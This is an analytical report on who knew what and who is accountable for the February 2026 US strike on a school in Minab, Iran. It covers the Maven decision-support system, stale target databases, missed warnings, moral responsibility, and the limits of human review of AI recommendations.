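# Responsibility for AI-supported military strikes: reconstructing what was known and who is accountable

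## How an AI-supported strike is decided and what responsibility means

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and match a weapon to it. In the United States, a planned strike involves intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers, weapons specialists and at least one commander. They get much of their information about a target from databases and software, some of which now uses artificial intelligence (AI). When such a strike goes wrong, investigators, courts and the public ask what information existed, who had it and who should answer for the result. A recent example is the American strike of 28 February 2026 that hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The answers to these questions depend heavily on how the armed forces divide the work.

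### The Maven Smart System

The best-known program for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. By March 2026, every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in each region of the world) used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

Maven shows its user a map that draws on many data feeds. The version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and put a yellow box around possible targets, and a person checks the labels. The user can then select a target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance,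 fuel and time to strike, send the order and watch the result. A large language model (Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war) answers questions in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Before Maven, staff moved the same data by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

Maven makes targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS also says Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence covers time and headcount and includes no error rates. Part of its account comes from unpublished Palantir documents.

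Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides.

### The life of a planned target

Planned targets are those that staff know about early enough to include in a plan. Other targets turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, and go through the same steps in compressed form. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating planned targets with fixed ones, since planners can often schedule attacks on mobile targets too. The steps below come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which a newer edition has since replaced. In practice, some of the steps overlap. The example target used here is a naval fuel depot on the edge of a port town.

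**Collection.** The commander of the operation sets its objectives, one of which is to keep the enemy's patrol boats in harbour. Intelligence analysts study the enemy's fuel supply as a system, from refinery to pump, and judge which parts the boats need most. When the analysts lack information, they request it, and collection managers assign satellites, drones or other sensors. Maven can be used once images and reports come back, because its models sort images far faster than people can look at them.

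**Entry in a database.** An analyst creates an electronic target folder for the depot and files it under an identification number. The folder is a set of web pages that holds intelligence, planning and legal information. The regional command maintains its target database in peacetime and in war. Former military leaders told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that Central Command's list grew over decades. The national database behind the folders also contains the no-strike list, which covers places that international law or a commander's rules protect, such as hospitals and schools. Software assembles a folder from the database each time someone requests it, so every later reader depends on the information in the entry, however old that information is.

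**Vetting.** The commander can then ask intelligence agencies to check whether the depot is what the folder describes, where the risk of a mistaken description is high or a site may have both military and civilian uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. The agencies' comments are meant to make the risk and uncertainty clear, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike", and they do not limit the commander's authority to strike.

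**Legal validation.** A board of staff officers reviews the folder and asks whether attacking the depot would serve the commander's objectives, and whether the law of war and the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when force is allowed) permit it. Military lawyers advise the board. If the depot passes, the board adds it to the joint target list, or to a restricted list if there are limits on how anyone may attack it. Validation and vetting test different things. A lawyer who reads that a building is a military fuel store can give sound advice about attacking a fuel store, but that advice is worthless if the building has become something else.

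**Ranking.** Air, land and naval commanders nominate targets from these lists for a given period. Planners, normally in the air headquarters, merge the nominations into one draft list in order of priority. If the list contains more targets than the available forces can attack, the planners draw a cut line to show which ones they expect to reach. Maven can suggest targets and help users set priorities.

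**Choice of weapon and estimate of civilian harm.** Specialists called weaponeers work out what it would take to destroy the depot's pumps or tanks. They enter figures such as the target's size, shape and hardness and the weapon's angle of fall into a computer model, which calculates the probability of damage. Trained staff estimate the harm to civilians for each weapon under consideration. The law forbids an attack if the civilian harm that commanders expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, and the estimate helps them judge this. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a numerical estimate must never be the sole basis for the decision. Above a certain level of expected harm, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides. Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or missiles that could carry out the strike.

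**Approval.** Staff condense the folders into short briefs, and planners present the recommended plan to the commander, normally in summary. The commander approves, rejects or changes the list, then sends an order to the units that will carry out the attacks. At least five such daily orders for air operations are usually in progress at once, with some being planned, one being carried out and one being assessed.

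**Launch.** The unit that receives the order plans its own part in detail. Staff are supposed to confirm that the depot still matters to the objectives and that its location is accurate, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. Albergotti, relying largely on unnamed officials, reports that human reviewers recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare new and old satellite images. In Maven, the order can be sent from the same screen where the user compared the options.

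**Damage assessment.** Analysts study images and mission reports to establish what the weapon hit, whether it worked as expected and what else it damaged. Maven displays the video and sensor feeds. The analysts may recommend a second strike, and their findings go into the databases for the next round of targeting.

For a depot that has been on file for years, AI may play a smaller part than the publicity about Maven suggests. Albergotti's sources say AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, whereas people have already identified a fixed site on an old list. If they are right, the software matters more for the depot in the later steps, where it matches weapons to targets and moves orders along. It also adds most in those steps to the number of targets a small staff can process in a day.

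In 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned against relying on automation for expertise. They gave the example of weather data that passes from one machine to another. The person who finally uses it may not know whether a forecaster has reviewed it, and may make a risky decision based on expired data.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Systems like Maven raise different problems from autonomous weapons, though public debate often treats them together. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a drone that circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects. A cruise missile on its way to the depot steers itself, but it is not an autonomous weapon because people chose the depot.

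Whoever launches the drone chooses an area and a type of object, and may never learn which radar it hits. With decision support, a person approves a strike on a specific depot on a specific day. This distinction has affected Maven's suppliers. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS recounts that Claude was being used in Maven at the time.

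The important feature of decision support for responsibility is that a person keeps the formal power to refuse. We cannot infer from this what that person knew or whether they had time to check.

### What it means to be responsible

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about military strikes often switch between them. Causal responsibility means only that something contributed to the outcome. A jammed fin that sends a missile off course is responsible in this sense. Moral responsibility means that a person deserves blame or praise for what happened. Legal responsibility depends on the rules of a particular body of law, which may be more or less demanding than morality. A careless analyst may deserve blame without having committed a crime, and a state may owe reparation even when none of its officers has committed one.

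Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. A commander can owe a full account of a strike even if he turns out to deserve no blame for it, and people who do deserve blame sometimes never have to explain their conduct.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gives the standard account of when blame is deserved in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). A person is morally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Blame therefore requires some control over the act and some knowledge of what one is doing.

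The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without the act. In a large organisation, almost anyone can argue that their act was not a cause because a colleague would have done the same. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for every colleague, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. If two officers both sign a form that needs only one signature, neither signature is strictly necessary, but both are causes under this test.

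Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A senior official can be responsible for an error he did not specifically foresee if he should have known that errors of that kind were probable. Compulsion also excuses less than officials tend to think. An official who says "I had no choice" usually had several choices, all of them bad, and he is still responsible for the one he made.

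Suppose one of the depot's buildings has become a clinic. An imagery analyst notices a new gate and a queue of families, and writes a note in her unit's own files. She cannot edit the target database and does not know that a strike is coming. The official who can edit it never receives the note. The lawyer reads a description of a fuel store and validates the target. The commander, the only person who can take the depot off the list, sees it as one line among ninety and approves them all, and the missile destroys the clinic.

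Each of these people is a cause of the deaths in the thin sense. Blame requires both knowledge and the power to stop the strike, but the analyst had only the knowledge and the commander had only the power. The workflow separated the two without anyone disobeying an order or lying.

If the commander learned a month earlier that many entries were years out of date, his ignorance begins to look negligent, because he should have expected a mistake of this kind. If the official switched off his notifications to avoid dealing with them, his ignorance was close to deliberate. It also helps to be exact about what we are blaming people for. The deaths at the clinic may be too much to blame on any one person, even if someone may clearly be responsible for failing to review the entry for six years. But if everybody's ignorance was innocent, the case may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap,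 in which someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible.

### Many hands and diffusion of responsibility

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible for it. Thompson (1980), writing about government in general in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the problem of many hands. He rejected the two usual solutions, assigning responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole, arguing that both distort what responsibility means. In later work he objected to the collective solution because, if only the organisation is responsible, its members are all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

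Thompson thinks we can find many more responsible individuals than officials like to admit if we stop accepting weak excuses. But he also thinks that the harm may be greater than the sum of the individual faults, even after everyone has received the blame they deserve. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, answer that claims of a shortfall "in principle" are too quick and arise mainly from how philosophers have looked for individual responsibility. Both sides take up the question after the harm has happened, when someone is trying to attribute it.

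Diffusion of responsibility occurs earlier. In social psychology, the term means the tendency of each person to feel or take less responsibility when others share a task. For example, every bystander at an accident may assume that somebody else has called an ambulance. At the depot, the analyst might not pick up the telephone because he expects vetting to catch the clinic. The vetting agency might give the folder ten minutes because a lawyer will read it, and the lawyer might trust the agency. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's rule that vetting does not share the risk of a strike can guard against this, since it makes clear to commanders that an agency's comments do not relieve them of responsibility.

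Either problem can occur without the other. If everyone works carefully and the missile still destroys the clinic, no one's sense of duty has weakened, but it may still be hard to say who is to blame. When two officers each skip a check because each believes the other has done it, that is diffusion, but a log with both their names makes it easy to establish afterwards what each failed to do.

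## How information is lost before it reaches the person who approves a strike

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab resembles the imaginary strike on the fuel depot. An American analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, but the people who prepared the target apparently never learned of it. Other signs were visible to anyone with a satellite image.

Most of what the public knows about the failure comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November 2026. Satellite images and a few named former officials provide firmer evidence on some points, but nobody has published what the approving officer saw.

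### The strike on 28 February 2026

The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once belonged to the base. It was one of more than 30 schools of that name for families with ties to the Guard or other state institutions, though it also taught other local children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The strike took place on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and when the staff heard the news, they called parents to collect their children.

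The provincial governor said the school was hit at about 10:45, but a father told The Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*) that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside the door when the first missile hit, so the exact time remains uncertain. Officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated information that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied, according to two anonymous sources cited in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore). Video from that day shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks (The New York Times, 2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in June he still said he had seen nothing to make him believe that American forces had hit the school.

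Counts of the dead differ. The most detailed comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm. Over months of work, it identified by name 123 children and 34 adults, including 26 members of the school's staff. A UN mission reached the same total of 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

| Who gave the figure | Where it appears | Dead | Children among them |
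|---|---|---|---|
| Airwars | Associated Press | 157 to 168 | 123 identified |
| UN mission | EconoTimes | 157 | no figure |
| Newsweek | O'Connor | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media | Associated Press | 168 | no figure |
| Iranian state media | Cohen and colleagues | at least 182 | at least 168 |
| Iranian officials | The New York Times | at least 175 | "most of them" |

The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, with 14 teachers counted separately. It is more likely to be the total, since Airwars could name only 123 children.

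### The wall

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Washington Post dates the wall to 2015 and the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The New York Times also found that the watchtowers near the building had gone, there were three public entrances, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. In an image from December 2025, dozens of people appear to be playing in the courtyard. Three news organisations examined the images and reached compatible dates, so this part of the story does not depend on anonymous sources.

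Almost anyone could have seen these changes. The play area appears in Google Earth images from as early as 2017, and a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to a Reuters report cited by Albergotti. Inside the US government, each entry in the target database has an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. In this case it was "probably" either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA, an anonymous person who knows the targeting process told the Post. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplies satellite imagery, which intelligence officers are expected to use when the DIA's data are old.

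Analysts seem to have missed the changes because they paid the site little attention. The DIA has historically given Iran's navy a lower priority than its missiles, or than China and North Korea. An analyst who did glance at the site would also have had to interpret it, since a new wall inside a military compound could enclose a warehouse or officers' housing, and only the playground and the painted walls suggest a school. Albergotti calls the changes subtle. They may be to someone who spends a minute on each image, but a reviewer who compared the 2013 and 2016 images would have had good reason to ask what the building was for.

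### The analyst's note

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this from a Los Angeles Times story. That story appears to be the same report as one by Bloomberg, because it includes a reply the DIA sent to Bloomberg, so the two count as one account. The report's opening lines, which LampLighter (2026) reposted on a news forum in *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe*, cite only "people familiar with the matter". Days later, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press much the same, but the same person may be behind both accounts.

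The two accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. In the Bloomberg account, the analyst flagged changes at the site, while the official who spoke to the Associated Press said the analyst had identified the building as a school. A note about changes would have given its reader a reason to look again, while a note identifying a school would have been a reason to take the building off the list that day.

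Only people who used the tool could have seen the note, and there is no public information on how many did or where they worked. The official said word did not spread well enough between the staffs and agencies, and that target developers did not know the building was a school. The information therefore failed to get through both because the link was missing and because nobody transferred the note by hand.

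US Senator Tim Kaine wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about this in July. His letter (Kaine, 2026) is a signed public document, but it relies on press reports for its account of the note, so it does not independently confirm them. Kaine also describes the analyst's concerns as "ignored", which suggests that somebody received them, whereas the press accounts say the note never arrived. Someone who reads a warning and does nothing is much easier to blame than someone who never gets it. Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target. If there was a procedure and the analyst did not use it, part of the fault may lie with the analyst. If there was none, it lies with whoever designed or ran a system that gave analysts no way to report a correction.

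### MIDB and MARS

The official target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the DIA oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. An analyst who learns something new about a building has to find the right entry and change it, or persuade the person who maintains it to do so. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Old data was a well-known problem. In the mid-2010s, information on some targets in Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

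MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, is meant to replace MIDB and automate much of this work, but the transition is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, flagged long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the assigned analysts' thorough analysis.

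The audit was not about a particular school, but it weakens any claim that senior officials did not know, through no fault of their own, how reliable their target data were. They had nearly six years after the audit to find out.

Even a finished MARS might not have saved the school. A link between the two systems would have carried the 2019 note across only if the software or a person had matched it to the right entry, and someone would still have had to act on it. There was also a shortage of people to do so. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, said on the record that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

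### Repeated reviews and old images

According to the same Bloomberg account, reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Kaine writes, more strongly, that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Neither dates the reviews or names the offices that did them.

The word "revalidated" may explain a lot, because validation, unlike vetting, does not check the folder's description of the target. A building next to a naval base will pass every time as long as the folder describes it as a naval building. If these reviews were validations in the strict sense, the reviewers could have done their job properly each time without looking at a new image.

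Reports also differ on the age of the images. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, gives it as seven years. *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a summary by the Turkish outlet Harici of a CNN report from July, gives an age of more than ten years for the record of the base next door. The date matters because it affects which mistake was made and who made it. An image from early 2016 or before might have missed some of the changes, and the mistake would be that nobody obtained a new one. An image from 2019 would have shown the wall, the separate entrances and the play area, so somebody would have had an adequate image and failed to understand it. The seven-year figure may also come from the date of the analyst's note.

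Wes Bryant, who called in thousands of strikes and later advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that old pictures are common in targeting. He said they are only a starting point, and a targeter has to check them before anyone attacks. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting standards.

### The warnings

CNN reported on 7 July 2026 that the target databases MIDB and MARS both contained warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use, and that alerts appeared in the platform where staff developed targets. Three anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders approved the strike lists regardless. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* repeated the two sources' account later that month.

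The sources also described the pressure behind this decision. Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards, according to 袁's (2026) summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. Analysts could not update thousands of records in time, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that could threaten American forces, and left fixed sites such as the Minab base for later.

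Unlike the analyst's note, the warnings were available to people with the power to stop the strike. Harici reports that a target could go onto a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. But it remains unclear who saw which warnings. Common Dreams reports that senior officials received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", while Harici describes automatic alerts inside the database. An officer who approves a printed list may never see an alert that a subordinate dismissed on a screen. "Bypassed" could also mean that a commander decided once, for the whole list, that targets could go forward without anyone clearing the alerts. That commander would be responsible for a policy of using unchecked data, even if he had never heard of Minab.

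The warnings were about the age of the data, and no source claims that any of them mentioned a school. But if CNN's sources are right, the warnings were a reason to doubt any old entry. This conflicts with what Albergotti heard in March, that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare an entry with a current image, checking the 1,000 or so targets of the first day would have taken about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. According to The New York Times, the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands. Ten minutes is a guess, the full target list was much longer than the first day's strikes, and these analysts had other work. Even so, a brief check of the targets about to be struck seems feasible, and its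 absence seems to reflect priorities more than a lack of capacity.

### Vetting and the no-strike list

Vetting could still have caught the error, but nobody has publicly established whether it took place. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the command also asked for the optional check of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip that check for the first day of a new campaign. Three people who know the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received an updated check, given the speed and scale of the operation. All four sources are anonymous, and they described what normally happens or might have happened, without claiming to know what happened to this target.

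If Central Command requested vetting, the agencies either missed the school or reported a doubt that was not passed on. If it did not, either someone decided not to ask or nobody thought to. Shanahan said on the record that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The account of the last human review before launch is also incomplete, because Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of old and new images.

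The no-strike list offered a separate chance to identify the school, because it covers schools whether or not anyone has proposed them as targets. Bryant told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. His office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, had been updating it until Hegseth cut the office's staff. At Central Command, the team that specialised in civilian harm shrank from ten people to one before the war, according to Harici. Bryant spoke on the record and has direct knowledge of the list, but he worked for the office whose staff was cut and may be inclined to think its update would have prevented the strike. Nobody has shown that the update would have covered Minab by February.

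A three-star commander normally approves a strike, or someone more senior does if the target is sensitive. In March, the Post could not establish who had approved this one.

### Why the same losses recur

Most of these losses could happen in any large organisation that keeps old records and works in a hurry. The simplest is the missing link between the analyst's tool and MIDB. Two offices describe the same building differently. Each description is consistent with the other records in its own system, and no one notices the contradiction because no one has both descriptions open at once.

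The age of information is easy to lose even when databases record it. Suppose an analyst corrects the imaginary fuel depot's coordinates in 2024. The entry is now dated 2024, but its description of the building still comes from a photograph taken in 2013. A reader would have to know the age of each fact to notice this. The reported alerts suggest that MIDB and MARS recorded something about age, but no public evidence shows whether this information was included when the target's data left the database.

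When staff or software combine data, they often lose the record of its sources. An old photograph of the depot might lead to a DIA entry, then to a line on the regional command's target list, then to a symbol on Maven's map. A planner who sees that the three agree thinks he has three pieces of evidence, but all of them derive from one photograph. To prevent this, a system has to preserve provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and every change made to it since. Provenance was evidently hard to recover at Minab. One person familiar with the strike told the Post that there had been "some confusion on why it was on the target list". Another said that officials had identified the building as a factory, and a third mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

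Doubt is also lost. An analyst may think a building is very probably military, but the database requires a category and the target list requires a yes or no. According to The New York Times, the DIA's "target coding" labelled the school as a military target when it went to Central Command. Such a label looks the same whether the analyst was certain or guessing. If each of 1,000 entries on a list is 99 per cent likely to be right, about ten will be wrong, and a commander who sees 1,000 approved targets cannot tell which. But the commander can know that some are wrong, which makes it difficult to plead complete ignorance.

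People stop heeding warnings when they get too many. Imagine that 600 of the 1,000 entries carry an alert about old data and that two of the 600 buildings have become schools or clinics. An officer who dismisses every alert will be right 598 times. Each dismissal that causes no harm makes the next one easier, and an officer who asks for a check each time will seem to be delaying the strikes. The alert is the same for a radar station in the desert and a building in a town centre, although a mistake about the second would be far worse. If alerts were based partly on how many people live nearby, they would be rarer and harder to dismiss.

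Staff can also mistake earlier approvals for new evidence. Suppose a careful reviewer misses a changed building one time in five. If five reviewers each examine a new image independently, the chance that all of them miss the change is about 1 in 3,000. If they all read only the same old entry, they will almost certainly all miss it, because nothing in the entry could alert them. The target's history will still show five approvals, which will probably reassure a sixth reviewer.

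The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three Chinese citizens, involved several of the same failures, according to The New York Times. The CIA worked from outdated maps and mistook the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff was overstretched.

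### The dispute over AI's part

In March 2026 most of the officials who spoke to reporters blamed people. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists in advance. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can review far more images and public records than a person can. A former senior defense official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list, because the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades.

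Other reports from the same month gave software a larger role. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, issued their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Hundreds of locations were added to the list in the final weeks, and the Post's source did not know whether the school was among them. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's part in the strike unclear, but also said the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The reports also disagree about Claude, the language model inside Maven. The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets.

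According to EconoTimes, a Bloomberg investigation published in September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The review found that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter. Some headlines oversimplified this, including IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). That article's own summary lists reliance on Palantir's system as one contributing factor, alongside old intelligence and reduced staffing. Palantir had declined to comment to The Washington Post in March. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems in the war had mostly worked as programmed, but that the people using them may be unable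 to keep up. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he did not claim to have seen the review.

These accounts can be reconciled. If MIDB listed the building as a military site and Maven drew on that entry, Maven could have recommended it without any malfunction, by repeating the old label. Albergotti's sources would then be right that people made the original mistake, and the officials behind Bloomberg's report could still be right that staff put too much trust in the result. If Maven's image-recognition models had instead misclassified the school as a military facility independently of the database, that would be a software error, but none of these reports describes one. A log of how the building got onto the first day's list would settle the question.

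AI could also have contributed without making any mistake, by increasing the number of targets that Central Command could attack. In CNN's account, the analysts considered the Minab base too unimportant to update before the war, yet a missile hit it within hours of the war's start. When a small staff has to prepare every strike by hand, low-priority sites tend to be left out, and the slower pace gives someone time to look again. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said publicly in March that AI tools could turn work that had taken hours or days into seconds. Checking whether a building had become a school did not speed up as much. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but that it can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions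 in which people exercise judgement.

This argument calls for caution. Destroying Iran's navy was one of Trump's main aims, so planners might well have put a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz on the first day's list even without any software. Analysts may also have meant only that records on a fixed building were less urgent to update, not that the building was less important to strike. And the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that old data and unchecked assumptions can lead to a strike on the wrong building even in a much slower campaign.

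Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make this kind of error faster, and that armed forces rarely ask for tools that would prevent it. After the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares each target with recent images and public maps might well have found the playground in Minab. But this would have produced one more alert about an old entry, and CNN reported that commanders had already approved targets despite such alerts.

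## What a human reviewer adds to a machine's recommendation

A person's approval of a strike is reassuring only if that person could have noticed a mistake and stopped the strike. Defenders of AI in targeting often point out that a person still approves each strike, as David Petraeus did when he discussed Minab, but an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it won't catch mistakes.

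### What a reviewer needs in order to catch an error

Suppose software recommends a strike on the imaginary fuel depot, where one building is now a clinic. To catch the error, the reviewer needs independent information, meaning information from a different source than the recommendation. One way to test for this is to ask whether anything on her screen would differ depending on whether the building is a clinic. If the screen shows only the database entry and what the software derived from it, nothing would differ, however long she studied it. A recent satellite image or a local business directory would differ.

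She also needs time to gather evidence as well as read it. Opening a stored image might take a minute, but getting a new one could take hours. If the strike is due before the new image arrives, she has to either approve it with her doubt unresolved or delay it on a suspicion.

A reviewer's competence includes knowing what a clinic looks like from above and what kinds of mistakes the software makes. The software's mistakes are hard to learn because AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs, as *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out. Experience may not help much either. Damage assessment can show the reviewer that the missile hit the intended coordinates, but she won't learn that she approved a mistake unless somebody finds out what the building was.

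Finally, she needs the authority to refuse a strike without ruining her career. Her formal power means little if she must justify refusals in writing but not approvals, or if her superiors judge her by the number of targets she clears. If the strike goes ahead unless she objects, a moment of distraction has the same effect as approval. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003, which killed three people. An automated aid made an error, and established practice favoured the automated settings.

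A person can formally approve a strike even when any of these is missing. The record may look the same whether the reviewer was an expert with full authority but five seconds per target, or a junior officer with an hour but no access to images. A low refusal rate is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the list is excellent or that nobody is checking it. An armed force could find out which by secretly adding entries it knows are wrong to the queue during exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch.

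### How much time each target gets

Nobody has published how many people reviewed the 1,000 or more targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, so the staffing figures below are invented. The table shows the average time available for each of 1,000 targets if all the reviewing had to happen in those 24 hours.

| Reviewers on duty at any time | Minutes per target with no breaks or other work | Minutes if reviewers spend two-thirds of their time on targets | Minutes per reviewer if two people also check each target separately |
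|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 72 | 48 | 24 |

Ten reviewers on duty would have almost ten minutes per target in the third column, enough to compare an old entry with a current image but not to order a new image, wait for it and discuss it with a colleague. Adding a second, independent check would halve the time for each check unless the staff doubled. A commander who personally approved all 1,000 targets in a 16-hour day, doing nothing else, would have about 58 seconds for each, so his approval would depend almost entirely on what others had done.

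The most useful choice is how to divide the reviewers' time among the targets, which an average per target doesn't show. Ten reviewers working at two-thirds capacity have 9,600 minutes in total. If 900 of the targets are radar stations and missile launchers that they can confirm in two minutes each, 7,800 minutes remain for the other 100, or 78 minutes each. Somebody still has to pick the right 100. An old building on the edge of a naval base may get two minutes if the reviewers sort the list by military importance, but 78 if they sort it by the age of the data and the number of people living nearby.

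The calculation has a limit, because the reviews for 1,000 strikes in a day need not all take place that day. Many of the targets had been on file for years, and staff could have checked them in the weeks before the war. The figures describe only the final check before launch and the review of targets added late. They can still be used to test a claim that people reviewed every target carefully. Anyone who makes that claim should be able to say how many people did the work, over how many days and with what other duties. If the roughly 20 people who matched a much larger targeting cell in the Maven exercises worked in two shifts, about ten would be on duty at a time, and they would also have to choose weapons and send orders.

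Experiments outside targeting suggest that people who have little time to review automated advice miss many of its errors. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of them. In one, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each X-ray of luggage, and those with automated advice accepted many wrong recommendations. In the other, people assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions spotted fewer errors in automated advice when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

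### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. A reviewer therefore has to judge when to trust the machine and when not to.

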